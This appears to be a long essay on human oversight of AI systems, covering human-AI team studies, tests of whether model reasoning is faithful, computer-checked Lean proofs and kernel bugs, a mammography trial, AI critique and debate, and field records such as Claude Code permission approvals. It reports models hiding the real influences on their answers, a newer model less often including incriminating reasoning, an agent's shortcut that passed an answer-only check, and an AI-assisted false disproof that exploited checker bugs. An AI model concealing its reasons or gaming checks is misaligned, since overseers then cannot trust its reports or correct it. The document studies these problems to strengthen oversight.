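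*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may account for the mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the whole problem alone. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is an extreme case. If the AI system's explanation is that the feed's composition changed at ten past two, the supervisor can check that in a minute, provided the plant has an analyser on the feed line. But she can't easily check a claim that the pressure "would otherwise build up". She has to work out the plant's behaviour herself, and the explanation has only made the proposal sound better.

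### People and AI together

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results, mostly from before generative AI, from experiments comparing people working with AI to people or AI working alone. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary, to put different tasks on one scale. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

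Better AI does not seem to have changed this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

When judging an overseer, it matters more how the person and AI together compare with the AI alone than how they compare with people alone. The solvent company already has the AI system and wants to know what the supervisor adds. On average, these experiments suggest that people working with an AI more accurate than they are will likely make its results worse, because they change correct answers as well as wrong ones.

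The results vary a lot around the average, and only 171 of the new ones included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers. An average score can also miss what matters in a safety case, because a person who spoils ten good answers to prevent one explosion lowers the average even though the trade is worth making.

The update found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of the task. Studies that used explanations also showed larger gains over people working alone. This is consistent with Spitzer and colleagues' overall result but doesn't show that people rejected more wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as ideas to test in further experiments, because studies that used explanations or divided the work may have differed in other ways.

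### When people did catch errors

People in these experiments often did not follow the AI when it was wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning for a wrong diagnosis gave a different diagnosis about 70% of the time. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by only 4.8 points, though by 9.6 among students. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to commit to an answer first, as these participants did, reduces over-reliance.

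Experts may also be more careful with their own work than with tasks set by researchers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their jobs. The four studies that found no such bias were all of this kind. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, physicians wrote much the same notes whether or not they had received the chatbot's assessment. This is good evidence that they didn't copy the assessment wholesale, but it doesn't show that they caught its errors.

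Even people with no relevant expertise can catch some errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 members of the public four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The model's first answer was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

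Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% with the model's help, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but they must also have missed about 100 of the 576 it got right.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several questions. Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the other participants when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

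In most of these cases, people had something to compare the advice with. The experienced aneurysm readers had their own reading of the scan, the X-ray readers had already given an answer, and the public could see the model contradict itself. The traffic light gave the physicians in their trial a second opinion. The supervisor has a paragraph and a few readings from the reactor. She would probably catch more errors if her screen showed the downstream level, or if she had to predict the effect of each change before seeing the AI's reasons.

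The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. If a supervisor can approve a proposal with one click but has to write three sentences to reject it, she will probably approve some bad proposals that she would otherwise have rejected.

### What a laboratory leaves out

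Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues didn't know contract law, and the answer would not affect their lives. A £6 bonus had no measurable effect on them, but that is weak evidence about how people act when a mistake could injure a colleague. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than others did, so studies of such people may underestimate how well experts would do.

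Laboratory results may also be too optimistic. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions in Recchia and colleagues' study, and its output contained planted errors in half of the cases in the physicians' trials. Someone who sees an error every few minutes has good reason to stay alert. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the supervisor could work for weeks without seeing an unsafe one. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how much skill she would lose in two years, or how well she would work at four in the morning.

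Participants in these experiments also have the authority to overrule the AI. Their final answer counts, and no manager complains about lost production. Most of these experiments therefore measure what people can do with the information, time and competence they have, but can't show whether people would dare to overrule an AI at work.

### Testing whether the stated reasoning is the real reason

Researchers usually test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a question that it answers correctly, then ask again with something added that should not matter, such as a remark that an expert favours another answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning includes the hint as a reason.

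*CRoS* (2026) describes how to score one such test. The disclosure rate is the share of the model's switches from a correct answer to the hinted wrong one in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. If a model switches on 80 questions and mentions the hint as a reason on 20, its disclosure rate is 25%.

Chen and colleagues reported that rate in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, and a rate of 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of hint. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

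Later models vary widely in how often they disclose that a hint changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed answers in 10,276 cases, and disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also compared the reasoning the model writes before answering with the answer it gives the user. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, although a short answer also has less room for detail. Either way, if the supervisor sees only the answer, she will often not learn about the hint.

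The newest tests come closer to the way companies use AI. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 models, including GLM-5.2, which Joo and Kim had used to run an air-handling plant. The researchers planted signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked questions that a model might answer differently to please the user. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material, such as emails, that the model received from a software tool. Some signs stated the preference outright, and others only implied it.

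Of the answers that followed the preference, Gema and colleagues counted how many came with reasoning that recorded a decision to do so. They also calculated how often a model adjusted its answer without saying so:

*silent adjustment = follow rate × (1 − disclosure rate)*

If a model follows the preference half the time and discloses this in 60% of those cases, it silently adjusts 20% of its answers.

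All 15 models disclosed less when the preference came through a tool, and less when they had to infer it. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 77. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. An AI system at a plant gets most of its information through tools. If it could read the site's emails, and one complained about lost production, it might favour higher feed rates without mentioning the email. The experiment used questions of opinion, so it doesn't show how likely this is.

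Planted hints may exaggerate the problem of unfaithful reasoning, because a model can follow a hint without working through the question. Du and colleagues cite studies finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. They also cite evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. Unfaithful reasoning occurs even without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of a model that may answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, and "yes" again when asked whether Y is greater than X, with reasons each time.

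Asking the model for its real reason doesn't solve this. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers reliably changed models' answers by inserting text into their reasoning. When asked to explain their answers, most of the models rarely mentioned the inserted text, especially if it was blatantly wrong. A company also can't assume that newer models will be more open. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

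### What careful reading can achieve

A supervisor who reads every word can still catch mistakes that appear in the text, such as a false reading or bad chemistry. She can also catch an improper influence if the text discloses it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals depend on something that should not matter, like the email about lost production, and that every disclosed influence is real. If the disclosure rate is 40%, roughly the lowest Young found, she can set aside 40 proposals, which leaves 60 affected ones among the remaining 960, or about 6%. If the rate is 90%, 10 are left among 910, or about 1%.

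Reading therefore helps, since the share was 10% before she started. But she doesn't know her own system's rate, and reading more carefully can't recover a reason the model left out. Careful reading may even make her too confident. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

An investigator can treat a reviewer's careful reading as evidence that the reviewer took the job seriously, but not that she had the information to do it.

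### Why deferring can be rational

Suppose the AI system makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. The supervisor catches 50 of those and also objects to 5% of the 9,900 correct ones, which is 495. Of her 545 objections, 50 (about 9%) are right.

These invented figures make her look better than Recchia and colleagues' results would. Their participants corrected 38% of the model's wrong answers and changed about 18% of its right answers to wrong ones.

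If each objection blocks a proposal, her reviews lead to 545 bad outcomes, from 50 errors she missed and 495 good changes she blocked. If she had approved everything, there would have been 100. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she does better by deferring to the AI, even though she can catch half of its errors.

At a chemical plant, the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Blocking a good change may waste some solvent, while approving a bad one may burn someone. She blocks 9.9 good changes for each bad one, so her objections are worth making if approving a bad change does more than about ten times as much harm as blocking a good one. She should keep objecting to proposals that could hurt people, and might reasonably defer on those that affect only the yield.

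Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish oversight that detects errors from a more demanding kind that also limits the harm the overseer's own interventions cause. The supervisor achieves the first, but whether they achieve the second depends on how much harm their interventions cause.

The low success rate also leaves the supervisor with less information. When she feels uneasy about a proposal, the odds are about ten to one that it is fine. She can't easily learn which of her doubts to trust, because a rejected change never takes effect, so nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

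Her authority then weakens. The manager sees production lost to hundreds of objections, and most of those he has investigated turn out to be mistaken. He may start asking her to justify each one in writing, or overrule her when the plant is behind schedule. A reasonable manager might do this, since he will be right about nine times in ten. But if he overrules nine objections in ten without looking into them, she will prevent about five errors instead of 50. Under the procedure, she will still have the power to refuse and will still be named as responsible.

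Better AI makes this worse, as the third row of the table shows:

| Situation, per 10,000 proposals | Errors caught | Correct proposals she objects to | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 errors, as above | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| She catches every error | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| The AI makes only 10 errors | 5 | about 500 | 1% |
| She objects to 0.5% of correct proposals | 50 | about 50 | 50% |

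Catching every error would less than double her success rate, while cutting her needless objections by 90% would raise it to about 50%. To cut them, she would need a better way to confirm that a proposal is sound, such as the missing level reading. Telling her to be more vigilant would probably increase both justified and needless objections.

The company can also have an engineer check each proposal the supervisor objects to. About 9% of the 545 disputed proposals would turn out to be wrong, compared with 1% of proposals picked at random. An objection is therefore a good reason to check a proposal, though a poor reason to reject it for good. The plant would hold each disputed change until the engineer had finished, if waiting was safe. The supervisor could then voice a doubt without having to be right, and the manager would have less reason to overrule her.

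## Checking results when the reasoning cannot be checked

An overseer can meet the information condition without knowing why an AI system gave an answer, as long as she has another way to tell whether the answer is sound. If the shift supervisor can't trust the system's paragraph of reasons, she might rely on a computer-checked proof, a trial of how well the system works in practice, or a warning from another AI system. Each of these still requires human judgment, and often the supervisor is not the right person to provide it.

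### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean, the language Bauer used to check a model of penalties, is made for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A textbook might say that the sum of two even numbers is obviously even, but a Lean proof has to include the steps: the numbers are 2*a* and 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*, their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, and this equals 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number. Other software can fill in small steps, but a program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

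In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that every proof in Lean has to pass the kernel, a small part of the program. It makes no difference who or what wrote the proof. An AI system could have found a valid proof by guesswork and given unfaithful reasoning for it, and the proof would still be valid.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish it. A program called nanoda took 28 minutes to check it, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

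The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
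4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption. On 25 November, Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed his checks.

Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's own guide to the proof, a 265-page draft dated 22 November, still relied on 13 claims that it didn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. Even without following the argument, people had enough information to decide whether to accept the theorem.

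### What people still have to read

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean refers to the "natural numbers", but in Lean these include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof.

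*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes an omission that could have made its formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis false. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Zeta has no value at the point 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Loeffler and Stoll's construction gave it an arbitrary one. The first version of the statement didn't exclude that point. If the arbitrary value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two other mathematicians noticed the problem. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the first version was harmless, but only by luck.

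For the Riemann proof, a person has to read about twenty lines on top of the definitions in Mathlib, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. Other results require much more reading. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The same post found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with accompanying Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

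A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. The kernel checks only the Lean version, so anyone who relies on a step in the written version has to check that step separately.

Checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Two proof checkers, Lean's kernel and a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

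Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of extra checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later De Moura reported some evidence for extra checkers. An AI system specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's developers have since added two more checkers, both of which accepted the Riemann proof. Each comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

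### Proof at the solvent plant

Suppose the solvent company builds a mathematical model of its plant and requires a proof with every proposal. The proof must show that, in the model, the change keeps each vessel within its limits for six hours. The supervisor would only have to see that the kernel had accepted the proof, which she could do well within ninety seconds.

In Alhazmi's experiment, five changes together drained a vessel about seven hours after the last one. Proofs covering only the six hours after each change could all have been valid without preventing this. A proof about a model also can't rule out a valve sticking in the real plant.

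The main responsibility would therefore pass to the engineers who wrote the model and chose what to prove. If six hours was too short, that would be their mistake. The supervisor would be responsible for making sure the check had run and for reporting when the plant stopped behaving like the model. It would be unfair to blame her for a flaw in a proof she was never supposed to read.

Mathematicians have begun to divide responsibility in a similar way. An earlier paper on the zeta function names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and the verification, while two people "take responsibility for its communication". Those two can answer for how fairly the paper describes the result. Nobody can demand an explanation from Claude in the same sense, or punish it. That matters little if a kernel has checked the argument, but otherwise a person needs to answer for the argument too.

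### Trials of people and AI together

Nobody can formally define a worrying shadow on a breast scan, so a hospital can't ask for a proof that a scan is clear, but it can test how well a method of reading scans works. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two methods. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan for risk and supported the radiologists in detecting cancers. High-scoring scans went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

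*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the system, Transpara, as a neural network. A radiologist could see its score but couldn't trace the calculation behind it.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

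Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain the difference, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show only that the AI-supported method was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly met that standard because the top of the range was 18%.

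These results don't contradict the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms. If automation bias made some radiologists in Sweden miss cancers, the trial counted those cancers against the AI group. The trial showed that radiologists and the AI system did well together, but it didn't measure how often the radiologists caught the system's mistakes. A hospital therefore can't cite it to justify a different arrangement, such as letting the AI system clear most scans and asking one tired radiologist to read the rest.

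### What a trial needs

A trial like this needs a great many similar cases. Each group had about 53,000 women, but the rates imply only about 82 interval cancers in one and 93 in the other. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the evidence that AI helps clinicians is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the system flags things in images. Diagnosis from a mix of notes and symptoms varies much more from case to case, so it is harder to test this way.

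The researchers also have to find out what the right answer was. A missed breast cancer usually becomes apparent, though it can take years. The researchers enrolled the trial's last participants in December 2022 and published these results in January 2026.

By then the system had changed. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1, which has a different architecture, had been available to clinics since December 2024. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one. But it gave a lower score to 11 cancers that the old version had scored highest, and under the Swedish rule one radiologist would have read those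 scans instead of two. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to the highest score and 24 moved down from it. The new version is probably better overall, but it makes different mistakes, and the Swedish trial didn't test it.

A system can also perform differently because its surroundings have changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites in Britain's NHS, the scans differed so much from earlier ones that they had to reset the thresholds. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing software and settings varied across 498 British machines, but it didn't measure whether this affected any AI system.

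The solvent company would struggle to run a trial of its own, because serious accidents are rare. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent cases, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. At five proposals an hour, the system makes about 3,600 in a month, so a month without an accident would show only that fewer than about one proposal in 1,200 causes one. To get below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 proposals without an accident, or more than eight months' worth, with no updates to the AI system in that time. Even that estimate is optimistic, because setpoint changes affect each other and the rule assumes independent cases. Trials on a simulator would be faster, but their results would be reliable only as far as the simulator behaved like the real plant.

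Where a trial is possible, it changes what people are responsible for. The hospital's managers are responsible for choosing a tested practice, keeping to it, and checking it again when the software or the machines change. The radiologist is responsible for reading each scan carefully and following the procedure. She isn't to blame merely because she missed a cancer, since about one in five were missed even in the better group. If the hospital installed a new version without testing it, she would have a good defence for relying on the score.

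### AI systems that criticise and debate

The supervisor could also ask a different AI system to look for faults in each proposal, which researchers call critique. This could help because confirming a fault takes less skill than finding it. She might not be able to work out that a feed cut is dangerous, but if the other system points out that the downstream vessel is 91% full and that the change will add to it, she can check the gauge.

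De Moura's account of Lean's kernel gives an example from 2026. An AI system found extra bugs, each a specific mistake in a program. Lean's developers could confirm and repair each one without having to trust the AI system's judgement.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read a debate between two AI systems judged claims about Covid-19 about ten percentage points more accurately than people who heard from a single AI adviser. The benefit was less clear when participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues read a model's arguments for both answers.

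Debate may also work less well as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treated oversight as a contest between AI models and rated them with the Elo system from chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every eleven games. With a gap of that size, the paper estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code. Both estimates assumed that a chain of intermediate models would help the overseer. A 52% success rate may be useful for research, but it is much too low for a chemical plant.

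### Shared blind spots

A company might hope to make up for weak checks by adding more. If 1% of proposals are unsafe and an AI checker detects 90% of those, only 0.1% of all proposals are both unsafe and undetected.

Now suppose the checker shares a blind spot with the system it checks, so that half of the unsafe proposals look safe to it. Those make up 0.5% of all proposals, and every one gets through. The checker catches 90% of the other half, so another 0.05% get through. The total is 0.55%, more than five times what the company expected.

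At five proposals an hour, day and night, the solvent plant's system makes about 43,800 a year:

| Checking arrangement | Share unsafe and undetected | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1% | 438 |
| One checker with no blind spot | 0.1% | 44 |
| One checker that can't see half the errors | 0.55% | 241 |
| Two checkers with the same blind spot | 0.505% | 221 |
| Two checkers that fail independently | 0.01% | 4 |

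A second checker is almost useless if it misses the same errors as the first. For this reason, HSE does not count an alarm as a separate safeguard if it uses the same sensor as the ordinary controls.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Using another supplier's model to check the results therefore helps less than one might think.

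The Collatz episode shows how a bug can spread from one piece of ordinary software to another. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had adapted that part of the design from the kernel. Nanoda, which a different programmer had written separately, did not have that bug but had another.

The company's tests can also miss a blind spot. If the engineers test the checker only on errors that are easy to recognise, they may well find that it catches 90% of them and trust that figure. A better test is to have a person thoroughly examine a random sample of the proposals that passed. In 1,000 of these, the person should find about one unsafe proposal if the checker has no blind spot, and five or six if it misses half the errors. This takes a lot of work, and it fails if the person can't see the errors either.

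Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks on the Riemann proof, so one Claude system was helping to check another's work. The checks were still sound because the results came from the kernels, which are ordinary programs, and other people could repeat the checks without Claude. If a critic only gives its opinion of a setpoint change, that opinion isn't backed by checks of this kind.

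If the critic flags the downstream vessel and the supervisor doesn't look at the gauge, she is responsible for not looking. But she can't be responsible for a problem the critic doesn't flag, unless she had another way to notice it. The people who chose the critic are responsible for finding out what it misses and telling her.

### Decisions that happen only once

Suppose an AI system advises the solvent company's site director to keep an ageing vessel in service for three more years. A proof that the advice is good would depend on a model of how the steel corrodes, and experts may disagree about the model. A trial would need thousands of similar vessels, and the director has one. Three years without an accident wouldn't show that the advice was good either, because even a decision with a one-in-ten chance of disaster usually turns out well.

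Hiring results are also hard to check because people disagree about what counts as success. A recruit who earns a lot of money for the company but drives two colleagues to resign may count as a success or a failure, depending on who is asked. The company also never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

Critique and debate may still help by raising a consideration the director had missed. But nobody can measure how often they lead to the right answer on such questions, because too few of the answers are known. The director might find a debate convincing and have no idea how much to trust it.

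The director can help most by finding a part of the question that someone can check now. An inspector can measure the vessel's wall thickness and compare it with the safe minimum. The director might then approve six months of service instead of three years, and have the wall measured again at the end. That decision would rest on evidence she could explain to anyone, and she could fairly be held responsible for it. If she couldn't get the measurement and had only the AI system's advice, her signature would not make the vessel any safer.

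## What oversight looks like at work

People already oversee AI systems in laboratories, software companies, hospitals and insurance offices, and researchers and journalists have begun to record how they do it. These records are rougher than evidence from experiments, because usually nobody knows which of the AI's outputs were wrong. But they can show how much time and authority overseers have in practice, which most experiments can't.

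### A right answer from the wrong method

The best-documented case about information comes from a computational biology laboratory. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes their fieldwork there, with notes from October to December 2025. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give ordinary research tasks to AI agents such as Claude Code, then examine the results and the records of what the agents did.

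In one task, an agent had to use data from a video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin of error, so anyone who checked only the answer would have passed it. When the team went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

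With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. The team caught the shortcut because they had a record of the steps, knew the proper method and had set aside time to compare the two. But they were testing the agents rather than relying on them for work, so they had more reason to look for flaws than most overseers do.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it goes wrong. Knowledge roughly corresponds to competence, observation to information, and control to authority. Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems Passi and Singh have seen, builders concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

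They also describe three practices, each with a drawback. One is auditing, which means reconstructing an agent's work after it has finished. In one study they cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

Monitoring means watching an agent while it works. Ryo does a simple version of this with a graph. When an agent works out whether a walking fly's leg is on the ground, he plots the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, he knows immediately that something is wrong. But the graph can't reveal every mistake. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph will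 still look plausible.

Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. When the scientists write more of the method into the instructions, the agent has fewer chances to make mistakes, but the scientists do more of the work themselves.

### What developers read and what they skip

Software developers probably have more experience of overseeing AI agents than anyone else. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the Data & Society report, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

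The developers rarely watched an agent work. They put most of their effort into planning the task beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards, and they had developed shortcuts for the review. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. Many skimmed its summaries or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the fruit fly analysis would also have passed a test that checked only the final answer.

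One developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair to the developers, but an employer who assigns more work than people can read closely can't claim that somebody reviewed every line.

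### Approving commands

The largest body of data about time comes from Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all commands, and someone who approves only 97% is too cautious. To judge the reviewers, we need to know which commands they should have refused.

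Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had already answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

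| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer with something to lose. But low stakes can't easily explain why they got worse during a session, since the stakes stayed the same. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or the classifier would block safe ones. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had a reason to make human review look bad.

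Many Claude Code users had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. By June 2026, about half of those who ran it from a command line had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

### Denying claims in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported on how the health insurer Cigna denied some medical claims. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of treatments that Cigna would pay for. It approved the claims that matched, and a Cigna doctor could deny the others in bulk without opening the patients' files. The program was much simpler than a language model, but the doctors were in a similar position to people who oversee an AI system. Insurance laws and regulations required a company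 doctor to review a claim before the insurer could deny it on medical grounds, and the denial letters carried a doctor's signature.

Citing company documents, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor on the job: "We literally click and submit."

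Cigna disputed this account. In a statement that OPB broadcast, it said the process let it pay claims quickly and gave its doctors time for more complex reviews. It has also denied using the program to reject claims without review.

The speed doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Cigna's policy may not have covered many of the treatments, and a doctor might have reached the same decision after an hour with the file. Some reviews may have been careful, but with an average of 1.2 seconds, the doctors would have had to spend even less time on the rest. So for most of these patients, the signature was not evidence that a doctor had considered their case. The supervisor at the solvent plant has ninety seconds, much longer than Cigna's doctors spent on average.

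### Finding growths without the AI

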